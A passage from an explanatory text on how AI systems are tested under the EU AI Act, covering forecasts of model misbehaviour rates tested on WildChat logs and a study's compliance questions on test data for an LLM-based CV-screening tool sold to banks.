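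Williams and colleagues also ran the same test on a public log, using 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 4 or 24. In 64% of comparisons, the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, where guessing would give 50%. Such forecasts are useful for finding a large problem but too imprecise to confirm that a small one is acceptable. They may also work less well for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's.

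### A hiring tool built on a ready-made model

Suppose a software company sells banks a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants and suggests a shortlist. The tool uses another developer's language model without further training. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements into 488 questions for such a company (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Because the company does not train the model, their questions under Article 10 are about test data, in line with Article 10(6).

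Several questions concern the context. Do the test CVs come from the country and education system where the bank will use the tool? Do they reflect the kinds of job on offer and the difference between corporate and public-sector hiring? Do they reflect how candidates present themselves, including their use of AI to write applications? A set of CVs from 2021 would fail on the last point, even if it closely matched the applicants' ages and nationalities.

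Other questions are about what the labels mean. If the "right" scores come from past recruiters, how has the company dealt with their errors and changing standards? Does the test measure skills the job needs, or a proxy such as university prestige? A tool could agree with the recruiters almost perfectly by repeating their preference for certain universities.

The questions also cover whether the mix of applicants is in proportion to the expected pool and whether the samples are large enough to compare groups. These aims can conflict, as they did for the green apples. If a proportional test includes only five qualified applicants with foreign degrees and the tool shortlists three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the group's shortlisting rate is about 15% to 95%. The company would have to seek out more applications from this group to learn whether the tool disadvantages it.

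Punzi and colleagues set no pass marks and have not yet tested their questions in companies that use such tools. The questions about sensitive data follow the old Article 10(5), not Article 4a. The list is most useful for identifying which evidence a company has forgotten to collect.

The company that sells the hiring tool may be unable to answer some questions about the model it bought. Under the Act, the model's developer must publish a summary of the training data and give customers general information about the model and the origin of its data. Detailed documentation of the training process and design choices goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A voluntary code of practice largely keeps this division. Yet the seller is legally responsible for showing compliance. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and help the seller needs,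 but Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office has not yet published its recommended terms. A small software company may lack the bargaining power to get much more than the minimum.

The company's main evidence therefore comes from testing the model's behaviour, and the company has to repeat the tests because the developer may release an update that changes the scores. It could adapt OpenAI's method by keeping past applications, where the law allows, and running them through each new version before switching. A recruiter could then review any applicant whose score changes sharply. This comparison would show what the update changed but would miss errors that both versions make, so the company would still need labels it trusts.
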